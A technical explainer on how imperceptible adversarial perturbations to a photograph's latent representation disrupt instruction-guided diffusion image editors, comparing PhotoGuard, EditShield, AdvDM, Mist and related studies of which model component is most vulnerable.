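# Adversarial perturbations of latent representations against instruction-guided image editing

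## How an instruction-guided editor uses the latent of a photograph

An instruction-guided image editor takes a picture and a short command, such as "make it snow", and returns a changed picture. Most open editors of this kind are latent diffusion models, which work on a latent rather than directly on pixels. The latent is a compressed array of numbers that a neural network called the encoder computes from the picture. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, too small for a person to notice, that is calculated to make a neural network produce a wrong output. In a photograph, such a change can shift the latent so far that the edited picture shows a different person, or nothing recognisable.

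Since 2023 researchers have studied these perturbations mostly as a form of protection. The owner of a photograph adds one before posting it, hoping that a stranger's later edits will fail. This reverses the usual roles in computer security, because the person defending the photograph carries out the "attack" and the editing model is its target.

### Encoder, decoder and denoiser

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail people don't perceive, and that a generative model working on pixels spends much of its computation on that detail. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$. The encoder maps an image $x$ of size $H \times W \times 3$ to a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$ of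 size $h \times w \times c$, shrinking height and width by the same factor $f = H/h = W/w$. The decoder maps the latent back to an image $\mathcal{D}(z) \approx x$. They then trained a diffusion model on the latents.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion v1, the open text-to-image model behind the early editors, shrinks each side by a factor of $f = 8$ and uses four channels, so its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, a forty-eighth as many. The latent keeps the spatial layout of the image. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) describes the same property in the autoencoder of FLUX, a newer family of models, where each latent position lines up with one patch of 8 by 8 pixels, although the encoder's convolutions also draw on the pixels around it.

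The compression loses some information. For an autoencoder with $f = 8$ and four channels, Rombach and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of pixel error) of about 24 decibels between the original and reconstructed images. That corresponds to a typical error of roughly 16 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, several times larger than the changes that most of the protective perturbations make.

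Imperceptible perturbations can change a photograph's latent, even though Rombach and colleagues describe the latent space as one from which imperceptible detail has been removed. An encoder that discarded every imperceptible change would be immune, but they trained theirs to reconstruct ordinary images convincingly, with a mild penalty that keeps the latents from spreading too widely. Neither goal forces the encoder to discard an unusual invisible pattern computed to change its output.

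The third component is the denoiser, a U-Net (a convolutional network) in Stable Diffusion v1 and a transformer in newer models. Training adds noise to a clean latent $z_0$ by a one-line formula:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so $z_t$ is almost pure noise when $t$ is large. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $z_t$. To make a picture, the program starts from random noise, removes a portion of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the result.

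### InstructPix2Pix: the photograph as a condition

In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) turned Stable Diffusion into an editor that follows written instructions. They had no large collection of before-and-after pictures to train on, so they generated one. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 hand-written examples and used it to produce about 450,000 sets, each containing a caption, an edit instruction and the edited caption. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate a pair of pictures from each pair of captions, with Prompt-to-Prompt keeping the two pictures similar. On these pairs they trained a denoiser to produce the "after" latent, given the "before" picture and the instruction.

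An edit at 512 by 512 pixels runs like this:

1. The encoder computes the latent $\mathcal{E}(c_I)$ of the source photograph $c_I$.
2. A text encoder converts the instruction $c_T$ into vectors.
3. The program fills another array of 64 × 64 × 4 with random noise. This array contains nothing of the photograph.
4. At each of 100 steps, the program stacks the noisy array and the source latent along their channels, which gives the denoiser an input of 64 × 64 × 8. The denoiser predicts the noise in the first four channels, and the program removes some of it.
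5. The decoder turns the finished latent into the edited picture.

The source latent $\mathcal{E}(c_I)$ receives no noise and stays the same through all 100 steps. The photograph affects the result only through this latent, so shifting it changes the input to every step.

Two dials control how closely the edit follows the photograph and how closely it follows the instruction. At every step the program asks the denoiser for three predictions: one with neither input, one with the photograph alone, and one with both. It combines them as

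$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)]$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty input, $s_I$ is the image scale and $s_T$ is the text scale. With both scales at 1, everything cancels except the prediction with both inputs. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10.

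The photograph appears in both brackets of the formula, so a perturbation to its latent can affect both. The second bracket is the effect of the instruction *given this source latent*, and the program multiplies it by a large number. With $s_I = 1.5$ and $s_T = 7.5$, the prediction with both inputs has a weight of 7.5, the one with the photograph alone has −6, and the one with neither has −0.5. A corrupted source latent can therefore change how the instruction alters the picture, as well as spoil the copying of the photograph. The amount of damage depends on the network and can't be determined from the formula alone.

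### SDEdit: the photograph as a starting point

An older method, *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), uses the photograph differently. It adds noise to the input image and then denoises the result, with no training specific to editing. In the version for latent diffusion models, the program takes the source latent as $z_0$ in the noising formula, noises it directly to an intermediate step $t$, and denoises from there under a new text prompt. A strength setting determines how large $t$ is. The user has to describe the desired picture rather than give an editing command, because the underlying model was trained on captions.

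Suppose a perturbation shifts the source latent by $\Delta z$. In SDEdit, the shift enters once, at the start, where the noising formula shrinks it to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\Delta z$ and adds fresh noise. In InstructPix2Pix, it enters at full size at every step. Whether this makes InstructPix2Pix easier to disrupt depends partly on how heavily the trained network relies on its condition. A result obtained with one method may therefore not hold for the other, and this also applies to the quality of ordinary edits. Brooks and colleagues found that SDEdit coped with changes of style but struggled to preserve identity when the change was larger.

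### Source tokens in the FLUX editors

FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2, both from Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. They also use rectified flow, a variant of diffusion in which a straight line connects the noise to the clean latent, and the network predicts the velocity along that line instead of the noise.

According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the latent has 16 channels. A 512 by 512 image therefore becomes 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, four times as many as in Stable Diffusion v1. The program packs them into patches of 2 by 2 positions. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Copying as Defense* that this produces a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels.

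InstructPix2Pix stacks the source latent behind the noisy one, position by position. Kontext instead puts the source tokens, the tokens of the image it is generating, and the instruction tokens in one sequence. Each image token carries coordinates for its position. Through attention, the transformer's mechanism for mixing information between tokens, every generated token can draw on any part of the source and any word of the instruction. DeContext and Copying as Defense, two methods for protecting images against these editors, tamper with this attention. At the end, the program discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

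FLUX.2 appears to work the same way. Black Forest Labs (2025) describes it as a single model for generating and editing images that combines a rectified flow transformer with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model and accepts up to ten reference images. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes its transformer as a multimodal diffusion transformer that denoises encoded image latents, and Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the side-by-side layout as standard for editors of that design. The photograph still passes through an encoder before it reaches the denoiser.

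### What the owner knows

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, coined the term *immunization* for adding a perturbation to a photograph before sharing it. Their method, PhotoGuard, was meant to make manipulation harder. They did not claim to make it impossible, since anyone can still use Photoshop.

The owner of a photograph has to protect it before anyone tries to edit it. *EditShield* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a method that moves the latent so that the edited subject no longer matches the original, states the usual assumptions. The owner, or a service acting for the owner, has the editing model's weights and plenty of computing power, but does not know what instruction a stranger will type, or even whether it will add an object or change the style.

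Much of the work targets the encoder because a photograph's owner doesn't know what instruction the editor will receive. The latent of a photograph is the same whatever the instruction, so an owner who disrupts it need not guess the words. An encoder attack also takes little computation because it never runs the denoiser. However, it assumes that the owner has access to the model's weights, which is reasonable for open models but false for commercial editors that people can use only through a website. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

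Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Salman and colleagues want edits that look unrealistic or are unrelated to the original. Chen and colleagues accept either a mismatched subject or very poor quality. Abdel Magid and colleagues require only that the editor fail to make the requested change to the person or thing in the photograph, so they also count an attack as successful if the editor returns the photograph unedited.

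### Computing a perturbation

The protected photograph is $x + \delta$. The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the noise above, which uses the same letter) is the most that any pixel value may change, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. With a budget of 4/255, a red value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124.

An *untargeted* encoder attack pushes the latent away from where it was. It maximises the latent deviation, the distance between the perturbed and the clean latent:

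$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)\|_2^2$$

A *targeted* attack moves the photograph's latent towards a chosen one, $z_{\text{targ}}$, for instance the latent of a plain grey image, by minimising $\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$. EditShield is untargeted and PhotoGuard's encoder attack is targeted. The same distinction applies to attacks that also run the denoiser and try to change the finished picture.

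Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves either problem. The program calculates how the objective would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the helpful direction, clips whatever has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats. In a common form, for an objective $L$ to maximise and a step size $\eta$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta)\big)$$

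The untargeted version cannot start at $\delta = 0$, because the distance is at its minimum of zero there. The gradient is also zero, so the program has no direction to move in. Chen and colleagues therefore start from the photograph plus a little random noise.

Such small steps can move a latent far because their effects can add up. Suppose one latent number depended equally on the 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 pixel values in its patch. If each value shifted by one unit in a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, and their total would typically be about 14, the square root of 192. If the signs were chosen so that every shift pushed the same way, the total would be 192. Real encoders are not linear and do not weigh pixels equally, but PGD also works by combining many tiny changes that push in the same direction.

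A blur or a slight rotation can also disrupt that agreement, and photographs routinely undergo such operations even when nobody is trying to remove the protection. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the perturbation's average effect over a set $F$ of random transformations $f$. EditShield maximises $\mathbb{E}_{f \sim F}\,\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{E}(f(x+\delta)), \mathcal{E}(x))$, where $F$ contains Gaussian smoothing, a rotation by 5 degrees and a centre crop. A rotation or crop moves the latent even when $\delta$ is zero, so a large value of this objective is not due entirely to the perturbation. EOT also makes the perturbation robust only to transformations that resemble those in $F$.

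### Perturbing pixels and perturbing latents

In this literature, "perturbing the latent" nearly always means changing pixels so that the latent changes, as in the formulas above. It can also mean changing the latent directly and decoding the result into an image.

Phan, Huang and colleagues take the second approach in *Latent Diffusion Shield*. Their program encodes the photograph to $z$, adds a perturbation $\delta_z$, decodes $z + \delta_z$, and clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8/255. It then encodes the clipped picture and measures how far the new latent is from $z$ and how far the denoiser's output has moved. It uses the gradient of those two distances to update the latent for the next round. A faster variant trains a small network to produce the perturbed latent in a single pass. The trained network takes 0.13 seconds per image, compared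 with 20.2 seconds for PhotoGuard's encoder attack in the same comparison.

The owner still publishes an ordinary picture, which an editor will encode again. Only the part of a latent shift that survives decoding, clipping and re-encoding can therefore affect the edit. Clipping may well remove much of the shift, because an autoencoder of this size reconstructs even an unperturbed image with an error of more than 8/255.

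Phan and colleagues report that their method protected photographs of celebrity faces better than PhotoGuard did against Textual Inversion, a technique by which a model learns a particular person from several photographs and then generates new pictures of them. They compared the input photographs with the generated ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are. The distance was 124 without protection, 177 with PhotoGuard and 323 with the iterative version of their method. The lead was much smaller with DreamBooth, another such technique (218 against PhotoGuard's 192). They did not test instruction-guided editors.

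### Measuring a failed edit

The experiments repeatedly use three automatic measures, which do not all compare the same pair of images. Two rely on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space, placing an image close to its description. Below, $x$ is the source image, $y$ is its edit, and $I$ and $T$ are CLIP's image and text embeddings.

*CLIP image similarity*, $\cos(I(x), I(y))$, compares the source with its edit. Experimenters calculate it for the unprotected photograph and again for the protected one, and a drop suggests that the edit has lost content. A low value alone is weak evidence that the perturbation worked because, as Brooks and colleagues point out, a stronger edit also resembles its source less. For example, turning a lawn into a desert lowers the score even without a perturbation. The measure is also unsuitable when success means blocking the edit,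 since an editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets a nearly perfect score.

*CLIP text-image direction similarity* uses the same pair of images plus a caption for each. It asks whether the picture changed in the way the words did:

$$\cos\big(I(y) - I(x),\; T(\text{caption of } y) - T(\text{caption of } x)\big)$$

A low value suggests that the edit did not do what the text describes. The strength of this evidence depends on where the captions come from. Brooks and colleagues used a caption of the intended result. Chen and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, to describe the source and edited images, and combined these descriptions with the instruction. A caption generated from a ruined edit describes the ruined image rather than the intended one, so this version is probably a looser test of whether the editor followed the instruction.

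*Edit LPIPS* compares the edit of the perturbed photograph with the edit of the clean photograph under the same instruction, without using the source itself. LPIPS is a distance between the internal features of an image-recognition network, and it tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. A higher value means more disruption. Both edits must start from the same random noise, because the same photograph and instruction yield visibly different edits from different noise. Even then, a high value shows only that the two edits differ. Two good snow scenes with the same person in them can be some distance apart, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the person is missing from one of the edits.

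## PhotoGuard and the first tests of which component fails

PhotoGuard is the baseline for much of the later work, including EditShield and SRIM, a method for FLUX.2 editors. It has two versions. The encoder attack corrupts the photograph's latent without running the denoiser. The diffusion attack also runs the denoiser and targets the final image, which takes far more computation. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on which part of the model is weak, and two other studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about that.

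### PhotoGuard's two attacks

The encoder attack pulls the photograph's latent towards that of a chosen target image, such as a plain grey one. Salman and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255.

This attack doesn't touch the text prompt. In one example, a photograph shows two men watching tennis and the prompt asks for "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack the edit still shows two men in wedding suits, though with visible artefacts. The diffusion attack is meant to defeat the prompt too:

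$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the whole editing process (encoding, denoising under the prompt, and decoding), and $x_{\text{targ}}$ is the picture the owner wants the editor to produce, which could again be plain grey. With this attack, the wedding suits disappeared from the edit.

To compute the gradient of $f$, the program has to differentiate through every denoising step and keep each step's intermediate values in memory. Doing this for all the steps needed more than the 40 GB on the largest graphics card Salman and colleagues used, so they differentiated through only a few. The encoder attack needs much less memory. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, measured about 8 GB and 30 seconds per image for it,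 with 100 PGD steps. The diffusion attack also requires a prompt and an editing procedure for $f$, but the owner of a photograph usually doesn't know which ones someone will use to edit it.

Salman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.5 on generating variations of a whole image, using a method similar to SDEdit, and on inpainting, in which the user marks the area to regenerate. For each photograph, they searched for a random seed that gave a convincing edit, then reused it on the immunized copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation but doesn't measure how often someone who keeps trying new seeds would get a usable picture.

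The PhotoGuard paper compares edited versions of immunized and clean photographs across 60 edits. The Fréchet Inception Distance between them was 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the diffusion attack, but uniform random noise of the same strength already gave 83. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.75 with random noise, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. The SSIM gap of 0.08 between the two attacks is smaller than the standard deviation across images, which is about 0.1, although all eleven of the paper's measures favour the diffusion attack. None of the eleven directly measures whether the subject of the photograph survived the edit.

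They also warned that cropping, filtering or rotating the image might remove the protection, and that it might not work on future models. To address the second problem, they proposed that developers train new models to react to the existing perturbations, in effect planting a backdoor on the image owner's behalf.

### Attacking one component at a time

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, applied a single untargeted objective to eight components in turn:

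$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f^m(x,p) - f^m(x+\delta,p)\|_2$$

where $f^m(x,p)$ is the output of component $m$ for image $x$ and prompt $p$. For the encoder, this amounts to maximising the latent deviation. For a layer of the U-Net, the program runs the denoiser for 15 steps and tries to change that layer's output at all of them. The budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, and PGD took 15 steps of 0.01.

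The experiment used 100 photographs with five prompts each. ChatGPT wrote the prompts by altering captions and was told to leave the objects in the scene unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test edits that replace the subject. The two most relevant scores here are the CLIP similarity between the edit and its prompt (multiplied by 100) and the SSIM between the edits of the perturbed and the clean photograph. Lower values mean more disruption.

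| What the attack targets | Stable Diffusion v1.5, match with prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5, SSIM | InstructPix2Pix, match with prompt | InstructPix2Pix, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean photograph) | 34.74 | 1.000 | 34.45 | 1.000 |
| Nothing (Gaussian noise) | 34.18 | 0.198 | 33.98 | 0.197 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 | 33.94 | 0.125 |
| U-Net, ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 | 31.65 | 0.153 |
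| Layer just before the decoder | 33.17 | 0.169 | 33.75 | 0.146 |

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, attacking the U-Net's ResNet blocks (its convolutional layers) did the most damage by both scores. On the prompt-match score, where lower means more damage, the feed-forward layers came next at 31.72, then the self-attention layers at 32.37. Attacking cross-attention, where the prompt enters, hardly worked (34.48). Zhang and colleagues think this is because the prompt dominates that layer, so changing the image has little effect there.

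The encoder attack was about as weak as Gaussian noise, and slightly weaker by SSIM, whereas PhotoGuard's encoder attack clearly beat random noise. The short optimisation may be part of the reason, since 15 steps of 0.01 take a pixel value to the edge of the budget and leave little time for refinement. The edit strength probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues edited at a strength of 0.7, where Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule multiplies the source latent by about 0.29 and adds noise of standard deviation 0.96. At a strength of 0.2, the figures are about 0.87 and 0.49. Relative to the noise, the same latent shift is therefore nearly six times weaker at 0.7 than at 0.2.

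The ranking also changed with the task. In inpainting, the encoder attack lowered the match with the prompt slightly more than the ResNet attack did (to 33.04 against 33.44, from 34.40 for clean photographs), but the ResNet attack still changed the picture more.

The owner of a photograph may not need to know the editor's prompt for the U-Net perturbation to work. When Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation with one prompt and edited the same photograph with another, the match with the prompt fell just as far, to 28.27. But both prompts described similar scenes with the same objects, so this is weak evidence that the perturbation would work against an unexpected edit.

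### Edits that resemble plain reconstructions

Xue and colleagues asked why two other protections work. AdvDM maximises the error in the denoiser's noise prediction, averaged over random steps and random noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2$$

Mist combines AdvDM's objective with a targeted encoder attack, using an image of a repeating pattern as the target. AdvDM's perturbation has to pass through the encoder before it reaches the denoiser, although the method looks like an attack on the denoiser.

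Xue and colleagues found that AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard all changed the latent far more than the pixels, by up to ten times on a common scale. *CAT* (2025) also reports distorted latents under every protective perturbation it covers. Because a large latent shift could still be harmless to the picture, Xue and colleagues encoded each perturbed photograph, decoded it at once to get $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))$, and compared this reconstruction with an SDEdit edit of the same photograph. Both images showed the same kinds of damage, with distorted, colourful patches from AdvDM and traces of the target pattern from PhotoGuard and Mist.

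The reconstruction doesn't use the denoiser, so the denoiser's mistakes can't explain the damage to the reconstruction. This is most informative for AdvDM, which was supposed to work by causing such mistakes. Xue and colleagues concluded that the attacks barely affect the denoiser.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. It was made by eye, and the only SDEdit strengths reported are 0.2 and 0.3. At those strengths SDEdit retains most of the source latent, so even the edit of a clean photograph should look much like its reconstruction. The resemblance shows that the encoder's error is enough to spoil a light edit, but not whether the denoiser adds further damage in a heavier edit or whether a different objective could make the denoiser fail.

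Their other experiments give the conclusion better support:

- They removed the encoder from the attack and ran PGD on the latent itself. Even with a budget about ten times the usual pixel budget, the denoiser's noise predictions remained reasonable. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports a similar failure of latent-space attacks against DreamBooth.
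- They left the U-Net's derivative out of AdvDM's gradient, a shortcut known as score distillation. At the lowest edit strength the Fréchet Inception Distance went from 252 to 243, and at the highest from 297 to 299, compared with 62 and 84 for clean photographs. Memory fell from about 16 GB to 8 GB and time from 65 to 30 seconds. The attack evidently gained little from knowing how the denoiser responds to a change in its input.
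- They compared Mist with PhotoGuard's encoder attack, giving both the same target pattern. The distances at the lowest strength were 347 and 342, so Mist's extra denoiser term made almost no difference.

Xue and colleagues also reversed AdvDM's objective, so that the perturbation improved the noise prediction. This also spoiled the edits, by blurring them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AdvDM works because the denoiser predicts badly. The scores for the blurring attack also did not match people's judgements. In a survey, 53 participants ranked its score-distillation form as stronger protection than PhotoGuard, although its Fréchet Inception Distance was much lower (206 against 342).

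Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, extended the test to diffusion models that work directly on pixels and have no encoder. They maximised the noise-prediction error with a budget of 16/255 and edited with SDEdit. The Fréchet Inception Distance rose by 181 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, by 89 for DiT (a latent model with a transformer denoiser), and by 1 or 2 for three pixel-space models. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack also failed on pixel-space models.

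The pattern is consistent with the encoder being the weak component, but the models also differ in training data and resolution. One of the pixel-space models, the second stage of DeepFloyd IF, also takes a low-resolution copy of the image as input. Xue and Chen did not perturb that copy, so the model's good score is weaker evidence of robustness.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the denoising process, especially the ResNet blocks, is the most vulnerable part of the model. Xue and colleagues concluded that the encoder is the most vulnerable part and that the denoiser is robust. The two groups ran different attacks, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

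Zhang and colleagues always perturbed pixels, so even their "U-Net attack" went through the encoder. The gradient ran from the ResNet blocks back through the encoder to the photograph, and PGD optimized for latent shifts that would disturb the U-Net. Their encoder attack optimized for large latent shifts of any kind, including ones to which the U-Net may be insensitive. To test the denoiser alone, Xue and colleagues perturbed the latent directly under a fixed cap, which removed the encoder's amplification.

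Both sets of results make sense if the encoder turns a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the latent, and the denoiser's sensitivities determine how much harm a given change does. This inference could be tested by maximising Zhang and colleagues' feature distance directly on the latent, without the encoder.

They also maximised different quantities. Xue and colleagues attacked the U-Net's final noise prediction, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked the features inside it. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* describes how the differences between clean and perturbed inputs build up inside the U-Net but shrink again towards its output, perhaps because its residual connections carry earlier values past later layers. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) argues on similar grounds that attacks on the predicted noise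 alone miss weaknesses in the internal features.

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the objective matters. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, they attacked the U-Net's internal features in pixel-space models and report that they disrupted SDEdit, which earlier attacks on such models had failed to do. They limited the visible change with a perceptual measure instead of a per-pixel cap, so the comparison isn't at equal budgets. Still, their result makes it hard to call denoisers robust in general. Xue and colleagues' evidence supports the narrower claim that small attacks on the predicted noise rarely succeed without an encoder to amplify them.

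### The one instruction-guided editor in these tests

Almost all the 2023 evidence comes from v1-era Stable Diffusion models, and most of it involves SDEdit or inpainting rather than instruction-guided editing. The exception is a test of InstructPix2Pix by Zhang and colleagues, who judged it more robust than the standard Stable Diffusion models.

Their numbers support that judgement for the U-Net attack, which lowered the match with the prompt by 2.8 points on InstructPix2Pix and by 4.9 on Stable Diffusion v1.5, but contradict it for the encoder attack. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the encoder attack changed the edit no more than Gaussian noise did. On InstructPix2Pix, it lowered SSIM to 0.125, compared with 0.197 for Gaussian noise, and changed the picture more than the U-Net attack did. One would expect this of an editor that adds no noise to the source latent.

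The test still provides little evidence about how well the model follows instructions. The prompts were descriptions such as "An artwork of a banana split in a plastic bowl", while InstructPix2Pix was trained on commands. The encoder attack barely lowered the match with the prompt (33.94, against 33.98 for Gaussian noise), so the edits could differ greatly from the clean ones, for example by showing a different banana split in a different bowl, and still fit the description about as well.

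## EditShield: moving the latent so that the edited subject no longer matches

Chen and colleagues published their method, EditShield, in 2024 at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they tested InstructPix2Pix with commands such as "turn into a cartoon". The ECCV version computes a separate perturbation for each photograph, whereas a 2023 preprint of the same name computed a single perturbation for many photographs.

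### The objective

Someone who edits a photograph wants only the requested change. Chen and colleagues give the example of replacing a dog with a cat. If the cat appears but the lawn around it turns into a desert, the picture is not what the editor wanted, even though the instruction worked. The photograph's owner can therefore spoil the edit without blocking the instruction, by making something else in the picture come out wrong.

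The perturbed photograph $x_p = x + \delta$ should have a latent far from the original's. It should also look the same as the original, because a visible pattern might lead the editor to filter the picture or discard it. Finally, the latent should stay displaced after routine processing, which Chen and colleagues handle with expectation over transformation (EOT). Their objective combines these aims:

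$$\max_{x_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim F}\big[\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{E}(f(x_p)),\,\mathcal{E}(x))\big] \;-\; \beta\,\|x_p-x\|_2^2$$

Dist is the mean squared difference between the two latents, and $\beta$ is 0.2. PGD searches for the maximum in 30 steps and keeps every pixel value within 4/255 of the original.

The penalty on pixel changes may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the program sums or averages the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value in a 512 by 512 photograph changes by the full 4/255, the squared changes add up to 786,432 × (4/255)², or about 194. The penalty is 0.2 times that, or about 39, which is large compared with an averaged latent distance. If the program averages the squared pixel changes too, as code often does, the penalty is about 0.00005, and only the cap of 4/255 effectively limits the changes.

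EditShield's objective includes neither an instruction nor the denoiser, so, as with any encoder attack, the latent shift is the same whatever instruction the editor types. Chen and colleagues contrast this with protections against personalisation, which could rely on a fixed prompt such as "a photo of sks [class noun]", where "sks" stands for the person the model has learned.

The damage to the edit can still vary between instructions. EditShield uses a large latent distance as a proxy for a ruined edit, whereas later methods such as *SPIN* (2026) push the edited result itself away from the edit of the clean photograph.

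### Why the search starts from noise

A short calculation shows when PGD needs a random start and how the transformations change the problem. Let $a_f = \mathcal{E}(f(x)) - \mathcal{E}(x)$ be the latent shift that a transformation $f$ causes by itself, with no perturbation. Let $J_f$ be the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in the photograph's pixels to changes in the transformed picture's latent. For a small $\delta$,

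$$\|\mathcal{E}(f(x+\delta))-\mathcal{E}(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \|a_f\|_2^2 \;+\; 2\,a_f^{\top}J_f\,\delta \;+\; \|J_f\,\delta\|_2^2$$

Without transformations, $a_f$ is zero and only $\|J_f\delta\|_2^2$ remains. Its gradient, $2J_f^{\top}J_f\,\delta$, is zero when $\delta$ is zero, so PGD needs the random start.

With transformations, the gradient at $\delta = 0$ is $2J_f^{\top}a_f$, which is generally not zero, so PGD could start from the clean photograph, but Chen and colleagues still add the noise. The initial direction then comes largely from the term $2a_f^{\top}J_f\delta$, which increases as the perturbation pushes the latent further in the direction the crop or rotation has already moved it.

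That existing shift is probably large. Rotating a 512-pixel picture by 5 degrees moves the midpoint of each side by about 22 pixels, or nearly three positions in the latent. The optimization may therefore partly exaggerate the rotation, and it isn't obvious that this helps when the editor uses the photograph as posted. Comparing $\mathcal{E}(f(x+\delta))$ with $\mathcal{E}(f(x))$ would remove $a_f$ from the objective, but it would make the random start necessary again.

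### A linear example

Suppose one latent value is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixel values, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 4/255, the largest possible shift comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight and lowering every pixel with a negative one:

$$1000 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.157$$

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift is typically

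$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.005$$

Every pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned pattern moves the latent about 32 times as far.

PGD quickly turns random noise into a perturbation that shifts the latent much further. If $w$ is the list of weights, the objective without transformations is $(w^{\top}\delta)^2$, and its gradient is $2(w^{\top}\delta)\,w$. If the random start shifts the latent by +0.005, each pixel's gradient has the same sign as its weight. The common version of PGD uses only this sign, so every pixel moves in the right direction from the first step. Eight steps of 1/255 are enough to move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other, and the search ends at +0.157. If the noise had shifted the latent by −0.005, the search would have ended at −0.157, which is just as far from the original.

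A real encoder's latent is harder to move because its values depend on many of the same pixels. If each of the 16,384 latent values in Stable Diffusion v1 drew on 1,000 pixel values, an average pixel value would feed into about 21 of them, and raising it might move some in the intended direction and others in the opposite direction. The result of PGD is therefore a compromise that favours combinations of latent values to which many pixels contribute in the same direction. The slopes also change as the picture changes, so the program recalculates them at every step.

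The budget has a proportional effect in the linear case. At 1/255 the largest shift is 0.039 and at 8/255 it is 0.314.

Blurring can undo the alignment if the pattern is fine. Chen and colleagues include in $F$ a Gaussian filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels and has a standard deviation of 1.5. If the weights alternate from one column of pixels to the next, the best perturbation is one-pixel stripes. The filter leaves about 6% of their strength, so the latent shift falls from 0.157 to 0.010. A wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 62%. Including the filter in the optimisation therefore makes PGD favour coarser patterns, even if finer ones would move the latent further in an unblurred photograph.

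### From a shifted latent to a different subject

Chen and colleagues' first example uses a picture of a girl and the instruction "turn into a cartoon". Editing the clean picture produces an image that still shows the girl, while editing the protected picture replaces her with a group of cartoon characters.

This may happen because the instruction doesn't mention the girl, which leaves the source latent as the denoiser's only information about her. InstructPix2Pix feeds that latent to the denoiser at every step. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), which adapts EditShield as a baseline for protecting photographs from being converted into video, gives this repeated use as the reason for targeting the latent.

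If the shifted latent no longer resembles the latent of one girl, the denoiser produces a cartoon of something else. It removes noise gradually, and the early steps largely settle the layout. Once several figures have begun to form, the later steps mostly add detail to them. The result is a plausible cartoon, as instructed, but it is useless to anyone who wanted a cartoon of this girl.

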